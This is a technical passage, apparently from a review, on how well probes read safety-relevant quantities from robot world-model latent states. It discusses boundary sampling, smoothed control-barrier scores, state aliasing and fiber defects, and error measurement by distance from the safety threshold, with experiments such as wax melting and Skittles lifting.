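In robotics, engineers can often generate the missing examples. Cai and Liu divide the distances between pairs of arm segments into four zones, from overlapping to more than 20 cm apart, and set a quota for each zone and each type of pair. They keep a random configuration only if it helps fill a quota. With the same total of 100,000 configurations, more than 98% now have the arms overlapping or within 5 cm of each other. The training data still includes long distances because, even when two wrists almost touch, most other pairs of segments are far apart.

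Cai and Liu also change the loss, so that false-safe errors cost more than other errors of the same size. For a true distance d and a prediction d̂, each example contributes

λ · |d − d̂| · (1 + η·I).

The weight λ is largest for overlapping and nearby segments. The term I equals 1 if the model predicts a gap where the segments touch or overlap, and 0 otherwise, and η sets the size of this extra penalty. Errors that make segments look too close don't receive the extra penalty, so training pushes uncertain predictions near contact toward "unsafe".

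Sampling near the threshold also helps a least-squares probe by moving the training mean μ toward τ. If the robot's probe trained only on distances spread evenly from 0 to 0.60 m, μ would equal τ, and the formula would give no bias at the threshold. The readings would still scatter, since extra examples cannot add information that the latent state lacks.

### Scores that jump at the boundary

A classifier probe's labels don't include distances, so the score that fits them best is high across the safe side, low across the unsafe side, and rises steeply in between. Suppose z contains the robot's distance with 5 cm of Gaussian noise. The best possible classifier using z would give a typical state at 0.25 m a 16% probability of being safe, one at 0.35 m 84%, and one at 0.46 m 99.9%. Beyond that the score can barely rise, so it cannot distinguish an obstacle at half a metre from one at 4 m. Near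 the boundary, an error of a few centimetres in the distance can move the score across most of its range.

Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, examined what such scores do to a safety filter. The earlier filter by Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy simply switches to a backup policy when the value function V(z) is too low. A control barrier function allows a gentler intervention. The filter chooses the action closest to the planned one that satisfies

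V(next state) ≥ α · V(current state),

where α is at least 0 and less than 1. With α = 0.9, for example, an action may use up at most a tenth of the remaining score in one step. This works only if the score falls gradually as the danger approaches.

In a simulated car, all the actions that the filter considered got similarly high scores from a classifier. With a smooth score, about half of the same actions came out as less safe. This comparison used a perfect model of the car, so world model errors did not cause the difference.

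Nakamura and colleagues connect the two functions with a theorem about Lipschitz constants. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the steepest rate at which it changes. Write L_ℓ for that of the classifier's score ℓ, L_V for that of the value function, and L_f for the greatest factor by which one time step can spread two nearby states apart. The value function satisfies

V(s) = (1 − γ)ℓ(s) + γ · min{ℓ(s), max over actions of V(next state)},

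where γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. If the present score is the smaller term in the braces, V changes no faster than ℓ. If the future value is smaller, the change in V is at most (1 − γ)L_ℓ + γ·L_f·L_V per unit of distance between the states. Solving for L_V and combining the two cases gives

L_V ≤ L_ℓ · max{1, (1 − γ)/(1 − γL_f)}, provided that γL_f < 1.

A smooth score therefore guarantees a smooth value function under this condition. The theorem gives only an upper bound, so it does not prove that a steep score produces a steep value function. The evidence for that comes from the experiments. The condition is also strict. The paper's experiments use γ = 0.995, which requires L_f to be below about 1.005, so nearby states can barely move apart in one step. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that the assumptions are not guaranteed to hold in a learned latent space, and that physical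 contact can weaken the bound.

LatentCBF smooths the score without extra labels. During training, it picks a safe and an unsafe latent state, takes a random point on the straight line between them, and adds a penalty if the score's slope there differs from a small target value. Another term pushes safe scores up and unsafe scores down, and the original classification loss keeps the crossing point at zero. The penalty sets the slope per unit of distance in latent space, not per metre in the room, so even a smooth score need not be proportional to the signed distance m.

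In 100 simulated drives, the largest change in the score within a single time step averaged 0.17 with the penalty and 1.2 without it. Average accuracy rose from about 97% to 98% with the penalty. The gain came entirely from a drop in false-unsafe errors, from 2.5% to 0.6% of all states, while false-safe errors rose from 0.63% to 1.0%. The share of unsafe states misclassified as safe rose from roughly 5% to 7%. The complete filter still avoided collisions in all 100 drives with the smoother score, compared with 97 with the unsmoothed score and 41 with no filter. It accepted actions only if their value stayed above a small positive margin, which may have offset some of the extra false-safe errors.

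In the hardware test, the robot arm had to lift the open bag of Skittles using a policy deliberately trained on both safe and unsafe grasps. Across 60 attempts from three starting positions, the policy alone succeeded 38% of the time and spilled Skittles in the rest. A filter that switched to a backup policy prevented every spill, but success stayed at 38% because the robot stalled instead. LatentCBF also prevented every spill and raised safe success to 80%.

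LatentCBF also trained its value function on a mix of actions from the task policy and the backup policy, so the smoother score might not explain all of the improvement. A version without the gradient penalty, but apparently with the mixed training, succeeded only 38% of the time, which suggests that the penalty was necessary for the gain. The mixed training mattered too. In a separate test with a fixed, unsafe lifting motion, a version with the penalty but without mixed data behaved erratically and spilled the Skittles in 20% of trials.

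## What if the latent state does not separate safe from unsafe?

If the encoder gives a safe and an unsafe situation the same latent state, no probe can tell them apart, regardless of its size or how much data it trains on. If the latent state records the distance to the threshold precisely but the probe is inaccurate near the threshold, a better probe solves the problem.

### Hidden from the probe or missing altogether

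Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider built a case in which a probe fails only because it is linear. They scrambled the true state of a simulated cart and pole with an invertible nonlinear function, so the scrambled vector contained the same information as the original. A linear probe recovered the state poorly, while a small nonlinear network recovered it with an R² of 1. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) makes the general point that a failed linear probe may only mean that a linear probe cannot recover the quantity well.

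The opposite case requires a definition. The fiber of a latent state z is the set of all true states that the encoder maps to z. Suppose a fiber contains a safe state s and an unsafe state s′. For any probe f,

f(enc(s)) = f(enc(s′)),

because both sides apply the same function to the same vector. The probe gives one answer for both states, and it is wrong for one of them. The best it can do on such a mixed fiber is to give the answer that is right more often. If 70% of the states on the fiber are safe, even a perfect probe has a 30% error rate there, and all its errors are false-safe.

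A fiber forces errors only if it crosses the safety boundary. If the mobile robot's encoder rounds every distance to the nearest 10 cm, all distances from 0.25 to 0.35 m share one latent state. This is the only fiber that contains both safe and unsafe states. The rounding is equally coarse at 3 m, but every state on that fiber is safe. The mixed fiber contains 2% of the test states, and any probe is wrong on half of them, so average accuracy can still reach 99%. A regression probe that returns the middle of each interval would have an RMSE of about 3 cm and an R² of 0.9996, both better than the original Gaussian probe. Within 5 cm of the boundary, however, its error rate is 50%, compared with 31.6% for the Gaussian probe.

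### How fibers become mixed

*Towards Safe World Models* calls this problem state aliasing and lists three causes: the observation is insufficient, the model compresses away a critical feature, or it fails to combine its observations over time.

The latent state can lack velocity for more than one of these reasons. When Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider cut the input of two world models from three camera frames to one, the probes' velocity error rose from 10–11% of the shuffled control's error to about 130%, because one frame shows no motion. With three frames, velocity is largely recoverable, but supplying the true velocity lowered the error further, to 1–2%. The models had therefore not extracted enough from the three frames to give the velocity precisely.

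Compression can remove a feature even when training appears to succeed. Toso, LeCun and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models*, analysed the common recipe of predicting the next latent state while keeping latent states spread out. They were interested in unstable modes, which are directions in which a small deviation grows unless a controller corrects it, such as the tilt of a balanced pole. Split the state of a linear system into an unstable part x_u and a stable part x_s, and suppose that the stable part evolves on its own:

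x_s(t+1) = A_s · x_s(t) + B_s · a(t).

An encoder that keeps only x_s can predict its next latent state without error, because the next value of x_s does not depend on x_u. If x_s has a Gaussian distribution, rescaling it also satisfies the requirement that latent states be spread out. Both training terms then reach their minimum even though the encoder has discarded every unstable mode.

The proof shows that such systems exist, but training may not end in this solution. In two linear examples, however, including a simplified cart and pole, Toso and colleagues found that encoders trained this way represented the unstable direction badly, and controllers built on them failed to stabilise the system.

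### The wax-melting experiment

Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You*, studied a safety condition that an ordinary camera shows only indirectly. A robot arm holds a pan of wax over a hot plate and must not let the wax overheat. An infrared camera on the arm's wrist covers temperatures from 57 to 77 °C. They labelled a state unsafe when the average infrared intensity of the wax exceeded 0.75 of full scale, which corresponds to about 72 °C. By then, part of the wax has usually melted visibly in colour images.

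The team recorded 180 trajectories under human control, with the arm moving only up and down. They trained the world models on 140 of these and held out 40. To measure how much each camera reveals, they froze the image encoders and trained linear probes on their outputs, using 32 of the held-out trajectories for training, 4 to adjust the probabilities and 4 for testing. Each probe's input was the encoding of a single image, without the history that the recurrent part of the world model adds.

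| Probe input | Average accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Normalised mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour image | 0.870 | 0.626 | 0.221 |
| Infrared image | 0.969 | 0.983 | 0.801 |

The colour probe's average accuracy is only moderately lower, even though the probe may do worse than one that always predicts "safe". About 10% of states were unsafe in the team's other tests on held-out data, and if the same share holds here, always predicting "safe" would score 0.90, which is higher than the colour probe's accuracy.

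Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of safe states and the share of unsafe states that the probe classifies correctly. A probe that always answers "safe" scores 0.5. With 10% of states unsafe, the colour probe's two scores imply that it recognised about 93% of the safe states but only 32% of the unsafe ones. The infrared probe's scores imply that it recognised about 97% of the safe states and almost 100% of the unsafe ones.

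Mutual information measures how much an observation X reduces uncertainty about the label Y:

I(Y;X) = H(Y) − H(Y|X).

H(Y) is the entropy of the label, or the uncertainty about it before seeing the image. For a label that is unsafe 10% of the time, H(Y) is 0.47 bits. H(Y|X) is the uncertainty that remains after seeing the image, which nobody can compute directly. Kim and colleagues replaced it with the probe's cross-entropy, the average of −log₂ of the probability the probe assigned to the correct label. Cross-entropy is never lower than the true remaining uncertainty, so subtracting it from H(Y) gives a lower bound on the mutual information. Dividing that bound by H(Y) puts it on a scale from 0 to 1. With 10% of states unsafe, the colour probe leaves about 0.37 of the 0.47 bits unresolved, and the infrared probe leaves about 0.09.

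The three measures differ because they score uncertain states differently. When unsafe states are rare, a probe trained on unweighted examples labels uncertain states as safe, which lowers average accuracy slightly and balanced accuracy a lot. Some of the gap between 0.870 and 0.626 therefore reflects the class imbalance and the choice of cutoff. A lower cutoff would catch more unsafe states without adding any information. Mutual information is calculated from the probe's probabilities, so it does not depend on the cutoff.

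The colour probe may score low for reasons other than missing information. Its score of 0.221 is a lower bound from a linear probe, so the image resolves at least 22% of the uncertainty, and a nonlinear probe might find more. The comparison also favours infrared, because the labels come from the infrared image.

Kim and colleagues also did not report errors by distance from 72 °C, so it is unclear whether the colour probe fails mainly between, say, 70 and 74 °C or over the whole range. The three measures cannot settle this because each is an average over the test set. With the best possible probabilities, the mobile robot's original probe would have a normalised mutual information of 0.92 on its full test set and 0.74 on states within 25 cm of the boundary, even though it does no better than chance at the boundary itself.

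### Why the filter left the pan on the hot plate

Kim and colleagues then let the robot hold the pan over the hot plate, with a safety filter meant to lift it in time. The filter based on colour images alone failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials, or 85%. With so few trials, the 95% confidence interval for its failure rate runs from 61% to 96%.

The classifier behind this filter used the latent state after five steps of history. On held-out data, its false-safe rate was 0.0% of all states, and its false-unsafe rate was 13.1%. Its training loss averages safe and unsafe examples separately, so the rare unsafe examples get as much total weight as the common safe ones. This probably explains why it erred toward labeling states unsafe, while the linear probe erred toward labeling them safe.

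The team summarised the classifier's performance with an F1 score of 0.92, calculated with "safe" as the class to be found. F1 combines the share of a class that the classifier finds with the share of its predictions of that class that are correct. With "unsafe" as the class, the same counts give an F1 of 0.61, because more than half of the classifier's warnings were false.

Those false warnings help explain why the pan stayed put. When the world model simulated the arm lifting the pan, the classifier labelled the simulated states as failures. The filter learned its backup policy from such trajectories, so its training did not favour lifting. False-unsafe errors usually cause only unnecessary interventions, but here they also undermined the manoeuvre meant to keep the robot safe.

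A simulation in the same paper shows the problem more clearly. A vehicle heats up while on a hot plate but looks burnt in the colour image only after it has left, so a cool vehicle and an overheated one look the same on the plate. The colour-only filter learned to stop the vehicle on the plate, since the images never show a failure there. A filter with infrared input drove it off the plate before it overheated.

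Kim and colleagues also tried using infrared images during training only. The encoder received colour images, but the world model had to reconstruct both the colour and the infrared image from its latent state. With this filter, the robot lifted the pan in all 20 trials. The classifier's false-unsafe errors fell from 13.1% to 7.7% of all states.

The normalised mutual information for a single image, however, was only 0.15, no better than before. Additional training targets cannot add information to a colour image, but they can teach the world model how temperature changes over time and with the arm's movements. Kim and colleagues suggest that the model learned which actions are safer without being able to judge the absolute temperature. Consistent with this explanation, the filter intervened at widely varying temperatures, often well below the limit, whereas a filter with infrared input intervened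 just before 72 °C. The low score for single images therefore did not predict whether the filter would lift the pan, although it was consistent with the poor timing.

### The fiber defect

Whether a fiber is mixed is a yes-or-no matter. Mootz and colleagues, in *Latent Safety Filters*, measure how much safety can vary within it. Choose a reference state s_z on the fiber of z. In terms of the signed distance m, the fiber defect is

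D(z) = the largest value of m(s_z) − m(s) over all reachable states s on the fiber.

If the latent state is z, the true signed distance is therefore at least m(s_z) − D(z). In the rounding example, with the middle of each interval as the reference, the defect is 5 cm everywhere. This doesn't matter at 3 m, but at 0.30 m it can be the difference between safe and unsafe. A designer can add the defect to the safety margin if it is finite and known.

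The defect can be large even if the world model predicts its own latent states perfectly. Mootz and colleagues demonstrate this with a system that has two coordinates:

dx₁/dt = u, dx₂/dt = b·x₁ − a·x₂.

The encoder keeps only x₁, so z = x₁, and the control input u depends only on z. A latent model that predicts dz/dt = u is exactly right. But safety also depends on the discarded x₂, for example through m = 1 − x₁ − x₂/2.

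Let x₁ and u be zero and let a = −1, which makes x₂ unstable. If x₂ starts at zero, it stays there, and m remains at 1. If x₂ starts at 0.1, it grows exponentially, and m falls below zero after about three units of time. Both trajectories have z = 0 and u = 0 throughout, so no function of z and u can separate them, even one that uses their whole history. There are also no prediction errors for a monitor to detect.

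If a is positive, x₂ settles down and the defect is finite. With b = 1 and x₁ held at 0.5, a latent safety score of 1 − z is 0.5 for every a. Over a range of starting values for x₂, the lowest true m is 0.1 for a = 0.8. For any a below 0.5, m eventually becomes negative. The impossibility result requires a hidden coordinate that never influences z, is unstable and can lower safety without limit. If the coordinate has some influence on z, a monitor may be able to reconstruct it, but how well this works when the influence is weak is an open question.

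A cart carrying a pole must stay within 2 m of the centre of its track. Suppose the encoder keeps the pole's angle and angular velocity but drops the cart's position and speed. Without friction, the pole's motion does not depend on where the cart is. Mootz and colleagues simulated two runs with identical latent histories. The cart left one end of the track after 1.8 seconds in one run and the opposite end after 9.0 seconds in the other.

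They then trained 60 small encoders on the cart and pole. Half of them had an extra loss that required the cart's position to be readable from the latent state by a linear map. For each encoder, Mootz and colleagues estimated the error of the latent model and the fiber defect, and checked whether the two together left any region in which the theory could support a claim of safety. Model error gave no useful indication. It averaged 0.96 for the plain encoders and 1.29 for those with the extra loss, with overlapping ranges. The estimated defect separated the groups completely, with medians of 0.803 and 0.032 on a scale where 1 is the centre of the track and 0 its edge. None of the 29 plain encoders in the comparison gave a usable bound, against 29 of the 30 others. (The team excluded one plain encoder because its cart left the track.)

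The plain encoders also show how an average error can hide a mixed fiber. A linear readout recovered the cart's position from their latent states with an RMSE of 14 cm on a 4 m track. Yet some pairs of visited states had almost the same latent state, even though the cart was near the centre in one and about 1.5 m away in the other.

These estimates come from samples, so they can miss the worst states on a fiber and do not prove any encoder safe. The encoders also received the true physical state rather than images. In the tests, 59 of the 60 controllers kept the cart on the track, including 29 with plain encoders, so a large defect did not mean the cart would crash. The number of usable bounds also depended on a design setting, the rate at which the safety score may fall. With the strictest value tested, only 3 of the 30 encoders with the extra loss had a usable bound, and no plain encoder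 had one at any value.

### Telling the causes apart

The easiest test is to train a stronger probe on the same frozen latent states. If its error near the threshold drops on held-out data, the latent state contained information that the old probe could not use. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* warns that a powerful probe may learn the task itself rather than reveal structure in the representation, and describes control tasks for measuring how much of a score is due to the probe's capacity. For a safety check, this concern matters less than whether the answer is available from z at all, since no probe can correctly classify both a safe and an unsafe state that map to the same z.

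Next, an engineer can add labelled examples close to the threshold. If the error keeps falling as examples are added, the probe probably had too little data. If the error levels off well above zero for both simple and strong probes, it is more likely that the latent state has lost information needed to tell safe from unsafe.

To find out where the information was lost, the engineer can bypass the encoder and train a new model directly on the observations. Yao, Polesello and colleagues (2026), in *The Perception-Physics Paradox*, did this for satellite images of tropical cyclones. They trained probes on several frozen vision models to estimate the air pressure at a storm's centre. The errors rose sharply in intense storms (below 980 hPa), and neither balancing the data between moderate and intense storms nor using nonlinear probes removed the gap. A network trained from scratch on the same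 images had consistently lower errors in intense storms, so the images contained a signal that was hard or impossible to recover from the frozen representations. In the strongest vision model, the latent states of intense storms also lay closer together and varied in fewer directions. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that pressure is inherently harder to read from images of intense storms, which may account for some of the rise in error.

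If the new model does no better than the probe, the observations themselves may lack the information. In that case another sensor is needed, because a second encoder on the old observations can recover only what the first one dropped. Infrared supplied the missing information for the wax, and a touch sensor did so when Kim and colleagues had a robot pour rice from an opaque bottle.

The most direct test compares pairs of states that differ only in the safety quantity. In a simulator, an engineer can place the robot 0.27 m from an obstacle and then 0.33 m from it, leave everything else unchanged, and compare the two latent states. If they are identical, the same latent state covers both a safe and an unsafe position, and no training of the probe will help. Mootz and colleagues used 600 such pairs in a later maze study, varying only the position of a block. *The GUI Is Not the State* (2026)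 uses the same idea for models that predict how a phone's screen will change. Its paired screens look identical but have different hidden states, so they need different predictions.

Neural encoders rarely map two different images to exactly the same z, because almost any change in the image changes z a little. The distance between the latent states in a pair therefore has to be compared with a reference, such as the typical distance between unrelated states or the size of the predictor's error. If the change from 0.27 to 0.33 m shifts z by less than the predictor's one-step error, a probe may separate the two on encoded images but fail on the predicted states that a planner uses.

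## How should error be measured by distance from the threshold?

To measure how a probe performs near a safety threshold, a researcher can group the test states by their true signed distance m from the threshold and report the errors for each group separately. The calculation is simple once the true distances are available, but a limited literature search found no study that does this for probes on a world model's latent states.

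In *Where World Models Break*, Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) looked for *LeWorldModel*'s worst predictions rather than its average ones. They used a probe to convert predicted latent states into physical states in Push-T, ran each starting condition with eight random seeds, and scored it mainly by the average of the four largest errors. With 64 tries among 12,016 conditions, their search method found a condition above a fixed error level in 54.7% of runs, compared with 10.9% for random search. But the score measures the size of an error, not whether it changes the answer to a safety predicate.

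### Setting up the bands

In a simulator, the researcher can compute q from the positions of the robot and the obstacles, then subtract τ. On a physical robot, q has to come from an independent instrument, such as a motion-capture system, whose error should be several times smaller than the narrowest band, or many states will end up in the wrong band. Some conditions, such as the spilled Skittles that Nakamura and colleagues labelled by hand, have no measurable q. The time remaining until the first visible spill can serve as a rough substitute for m, although it depends on what the robot does next.

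The width of the bands should match the probe's typical error near the threshold, which the researcher can estimate on validation data. A much wider band would mix states that the probe classifies correctly with states where its accuracy is close to chance. The mobile robot's probe has an error of 5 cm, so 5 cm is a reasonable width.

How far out the narrow bands should extend depends on the stopping distance,

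d_stop = v · t_react + v² / (2a),

where v is the speed, t_react the delay before braking and a the deceleration. At 0.5 m/s, with a delay of 0.1 seconds and a deceleration of 1 m/s², the robot needs 17.5 cm to stop. If it is closer to the boundary than that and still approaching, it can't wait for a better reading. An overestimated distance matters there even if the probe correctly answers "safe". Four bands of 5 cm cover this range on the safe side, and six on the unsafe side reach all the way to contact.

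The researcher also has to put each whole trajectory in either the training set or the test set. Consecutive video frames are nearly identical, so a random split by frame would put close copies of training examples in the test set and make the probe look more accurate than it is.

The results should include the false-safe rate for each band on the unsafe side and the false-unsafe rate for each band on the safe side. The next table gives these rates for the robot's original probe and for a version that adds 5 cm to every distance estimate.

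| Signed distance | Type of error | Original probe | With 5 cm overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| −15 to −10 cm | False-safe | 0.8% | 7.5% |
| −10 to −5 cm | False-safe | 7.5% | 31.6% |
| −5 to 0 cm | False-safe | 31.6% | 68.4% |
| 0 to +5 cm | False-unsafe | 31.6% | 7.5% |
| +5 to +10 cm | False-unsafe | 7.5% | 0.8% |
| +10 to +15 cm | False-unsafe | 0.8% | 0.04% |

If the researcher pooled both sides of the boundary, the error rate within 5 cm of it would rise only from 31.6% to 38%, even though the false-safe rate there more than doubles.

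The bias in each band, the average of q̂ − q, helps explain these error rates. Here it would be +5 cm in every band, so an engineer could subtract 5 cm from every reading. If a probe shrinks its readings toward the mean, the bias changes from band to band. If the bias is close to zero but the error rate is still high, the 5th and 95th percentiles of the error show how widely the readings scatter, and more extreme percentiles show whether a few are far off.

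A planner works with predicted latent states, so the researcher should fill in the table twice, once for encoded images and once for predictions as far ahead as the planner looks. *When World Models Lie* (2026) warns that prediction errors can make a safety filter overconfident in unsafe regions. The difference between the two tables shows how much error the predictor adds. Shi and colleagues made a similar comparison for one failure in a two-room simulation. The error in the predicted position rose from 13.2 to 89.0 pixels, while the probe's own error rose only from 1.13 to 1.66 pixels, so the probe cannot explain the failure.

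### True distance or predicted distance?

Grouping states by true distance shows how often the probe is wrong when the robot is, say, 2 cm inside the limit. At run time, only the probe's reading m̂ is available, so an engineer also wants to know how often the robot is too close when the probe reads 2 cm outside the limit. Measuring this requires grouping states by m̂.

The two rates differ because the second depends on how common unsafe states are. Suppose the robot usually keeps its distance, so that states just inside the limit are a tenth as common as states just outside it. At 2 cm inside the limit, the original probe answers "safe" 34.5% of the time, however rare such states are. For a given reading, Bayes' rule gives

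P(unsafe | m̂) = r·Φ(−m̂/σ) / [r·Φ(−m̂/σ) + Φ(m̂/σ)],

where r is the density of unsafe states relative to safe ones, here 0.1. (The formula assumes that the density is constant on each side of the boundary.) A reading of +2 cm then comes from an unsafe state only 5% of the time. If the researcher instead used a test set with equally many states on each side, the figure would be 34.5% for the same probe.

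Error rates grouped by true distance from the threshold still apply when the mix of states changes, as long as the probe's errors at each distance stay the same. Error rates grouped by the probe's reading are valid only for a mix like the one in the test set, and calibration curves have the same limitation.

Grouping states by reading can also hide the worst errors. Ghiasi and colleagues' network gave readings of more than 660 mm for five dangerously close arm configurations, so this method would group them with states far from the 200 mm threshold.

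A smooth curve can replace the bands. Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Characteristics Distance*, photographed a car and a dummy pedestrian from 4 to 250 m away on a test track, in clear weather and in artificial rain. They scored each detection by its confidence and its overlap with the true outline, then fitted a curve to the average score at each distance and estimated how much the scores varied around it. They summarized the results as the greatest distance at which the score exceeds a chosen level with a chosen probability. For one detector, rain shortened this distance substantially. The whole curve is more informative, because a single maximum distance can miss poor detection at closer range. They also measured distance from the camera rather than from a safety threshold.

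### How many test states are enough?

Suppose a researcher tests the robot's probe on 10,000 states, with distances spread evenly from 0 to 5 m. Only 200 of them lie within 5 cm of the boundary. If the probe is wrong on 31.6% of these, the 95% confidence interval is about

±1.96 × √(0.316 × 0.684 / 200) = ±0.064,

or 6.4 percentage points. The false-safe rate depends on only the 100 unsafe states in the band, so its interval is ±9.1 points. The same test gives the average accuracy to within 0.2 points.

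This formula fails when errors are very rare, and it gives an interval of zero width if the researcher sees none. In that case, it is better to calculate the bound directly. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases would be 0.99ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at n = 299. So 299 cases without an error show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 1%. Only 2% of evenly drawn states fall within 5 cm of the boundary, so collecting 299 such states takes about 15,000 draws. Showing that the rate of false-safe errors alone is below 1% takes about 30,000.

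A single error raises the required number of cases from 299 to 473. To have a good chance of passing, a probe needs a true error rate well below the limit. A probe with a true error rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 cases without an error. The robot's probe is wrong 0.8% of the time in the band from 10 to 15 cm, so it would pass there about 9% of the time.

The same arithmetic applies to error quantiles. With 95% confidence, the largest overestimate among 299 states is at or above the 99th percentile of all overestimates in that band. For the 95th percentile, 59 states are enough.

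All of these numbers assume independent states, but frames from one trajectory tend to share the same errors. If each trajectory contributes k frames to a band and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then n frames are worth only

n_eff = n / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Suppose the 200 states near the boundary come from 20 trajectories with ten frames each, and ρ is 0.5. They are then worth about 36 independent states, and the interval widens from ±6.4 to ±15 points. If ρ is 1, only the number of trajectories counts.

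The researcher can avoid estimating ρ by using a bootstrap: draw whole trajectories at random with replacement, recalculate the error rates, and repeat this many times. The spread of the results gives the interval. Even this is unreliable with very few trajectories. Kim and colleagues, for example, had only four for testing the probes in their wax experiment.

### Sampling near the boundary

In a simulator, the researcher can place obstacles at chosen distances instead of waiting for random draws to land near the boundary. Suppose a test has 4,000 states, with 1,000 in each of four distance bands: within 5 cm of the boundary, 5–10 cm, 10–15 cm and farther away. The error rate in the innermost band has an interval of ±2.9 points. If the 4,000 states were drawn uniformly at random, only about 80 would fall in that band, and the interval would be ±10 points.

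The raw accuracy on this test would be about 90%, because three-quarters of the states are close to the boundary. To recover the average accuracy for evenly spread distances, the researcher weights the error rate e_k in each band by the band's natural share w_k:

total error = Σ w_k · e_k = 0.02 × 31.6% + 0.02 × 7.5% + 0.02 × 0.8% + 0.94 × 0.0008% ≈ 0.8%.

This estimate has an interval of about ±0.07 points, compared with ±0.28 for 4,000 even draws, so the test near the boundary also gives the better estimate of the average.

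That advantage depends on the distant states being easy. If the probe makes no errors on the 1,000 distant states, its true error rate there could still be as high as 0.3%, which would add 0.28 percentage points to the total error rate. A boundary test should therefore include many distant states. The states within each band should also resemble those the robot will meet, for example in speed and lighting, because the weights correct only for distance.

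*ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026) used boundary sampling to study when a robot arm fails to pick up and place an object. The arm followed a fixed script, so this was not a test of a probe. Kim first simulated 10,000 attempts with eight properties of the task, such as friction and the object's mass, spread evenly over their ranges. Kim then found the range of each property where 30% to 70% of attempts succeeded, and simulated 10,000 more attempts where these ranges overlapped.

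A logistic regression fitted to the first round predicted failures with an AUC of 0.754, and one fitted to both rounds reached 0.780. The AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen failure than to a randomly chosen success, so guessing gives 0.5.

The gain is modest, and some of it may come from having twice as much data. The second round also covered only 31.1% of the transition zone, less than the roughly 40% that Kim expected from even sampling within the same ranges. This may be because the method searches for the boundary one property at a time, even though the friction needed for a successful grasp depends on the object's mass. The AUC averages over all pairs of failures and successes, so it does not show whether predictions improved near the boundary.

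### Testing in pairs

The pairs of otherwise identical states at 0.27 m and 0.33 m show whether the latent state changes across the boundary, and they can also test the probe's accuracy. A probe that labels every state "safe" gets half of the states right but never both states in a pair.

A strict score requires both answers to be right. A more lenient one requires only a higher reading for 0.33 m than for 0.27 m. Suppose a probe has no random error but overestimates every distance by 5 cm. It puts every pair in the right order but fails every pair on the strict score because it reads 0.27 m as 0.32 m. If the errors of the robot's original probe on the two states are independent, it puts 80% of such pairs in the right order and gets both answers right in 53%.

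*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested order in a different setting, without a probe. The world models generate video, and the benchmark compares how a robot policy performs in the generated world and in a conventional simulator. The boundary is a small change in the scene that makes the policy much less reliable.

One part of the benchmark is based on LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. Zhang and colleagues moved, turned or resized one object in steps of 2 cm, 10° or 0.1 times its original size, and ran the policy ten times at each step. A pair of neighbouring steps qualified if their success rates differed by at least 30 percentage points. The team kept 20 pairs for each type of change, fixed this selection of 60, and then ran the policy ten more times at both steps in each pair with new random seeds.

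Those new runs matter because chance alone produces many apparent boundaries. If the true success rate were 50% at both steps, the rates measured from ten runs at each step would still differ by at least 30 percentage points 26% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues use two scores to compare Δ, the change in success rate between the two endpoints, in the world model and the simulator. Order accuracy is the share of pairs where Δ has the same sign in both, and a pair counts as wrong if the model predicts no change. Gap error is the average of |Δ_simulator − Δ_model|. They also compare two independent sets of simulator runs to see how much of the disagreement is random. In the table, the best of the six models can differ between entries.

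| Change to the object | Order accuracy: best model | Order accuracy: simulator rerun | Gap error: best model | Gap error: simulator rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.089 | 0.950 | 0.517 | 0.035 |
| Orientation | 0.175 | 0.850 | 0.514 | 0.080 |
| Size | 0.154 | 0.900 | 0.504 | 0.065 |

These order accuracies are far below the 0.5 expected from random guessing, probably because the models often predicted no change. In one task, turning a book from 40° to 50° lowered the policy's success rate from 100% to 70% in the simulator, while three models predicted 0% at both angles. For changes in position, two models had an order accuracy of zero and the same gap error of 0.528, as they would if both had predicted no change for every pair. The best model's gap error was only slightly lower, at 0.517.

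The models did better on RoboTwin, a platform with two-armed robots, where the best order accuracy ranged from 0.59 to 0.76 across types of change. The results also show that an average can be a poor guide to behavior at a boundary. The model DW05 matched the simulator best on the overall success rates of five policies, with a correlation of 0.597, but its order accuracy was among the lowest of the seven models for orientation (0.31) and size (0.29).

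*BoardSafety* (Yang, Wang and Liu, 2026) applied the strict score to language models judging whether an electrical setup was safe for a particular circuit board. In each of 15 pairs, one setup was at 95% of a manufacturer's limit and the other at 105%. The best of the six small open-weight models tested, with 12 billion parameters, answered 69.1% of all 298 questions correctly when it was given the board's rules and had to reason step by step.

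That model answered 19 of the 30 boundary questions correctly, but it got both answers right in only 4 of the 15 pairs (27%, with a 95% interval of 11% to 52%). In the other 11 pairs it got exactly one answer right, as it would if it gave the same verdict on both sides of the limit. The models had the numbers in writing, so noisy measurements cannot explain these errors. Their cause is therefore different from that of a probe's errors, although averaging hides both in the same way.

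### Weighting errors by their consequences

How much an error matters depends on motion as well as distance. An obstacle 1 m away is urgent if the robot is approaching it quickly and irrelevant if the robot is moving away. Self-driving car researchers have developed measures that account for motion.

*Interaction-Dynamics-Aware Perception Zones for Obstacle Detection Safety Evaluation* (Topan, Leung and colleagues, 2022) examines phantom detections, in which a car reports a vehicle that isn't there. These correspond to false-unsafe errors and are dangerous if they cause hard braking. The paper assumes that the car brakes at 3.5 m/s² after a half-second delay. A phantom counts as safety-critical if any combination of steering by the car and movement by the phantom could still lead to a collision before the car stops.

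Of 4,644 phantom detections in a public driving dataset, 35 (0.75%) were safety-critical by this definition. A simpler rule, which counts every phantom within the car's stopping distance plus an allowance for vehicle size, flagged 305, including a stationary phantom off to one side that could not have reached the car in time. The smaller count is valid only if the real car reacts and brakes at least as well as Topan and colleagues assumed, and they did not test this in a driving simulation.

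Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, convert each error into a braking demand. If a car is closing at speed Δv on an object at distance R that moves at constant speed, the deceleration needed to avoid a collision is

a = Δv² / (2(R − Δv · t_react)).

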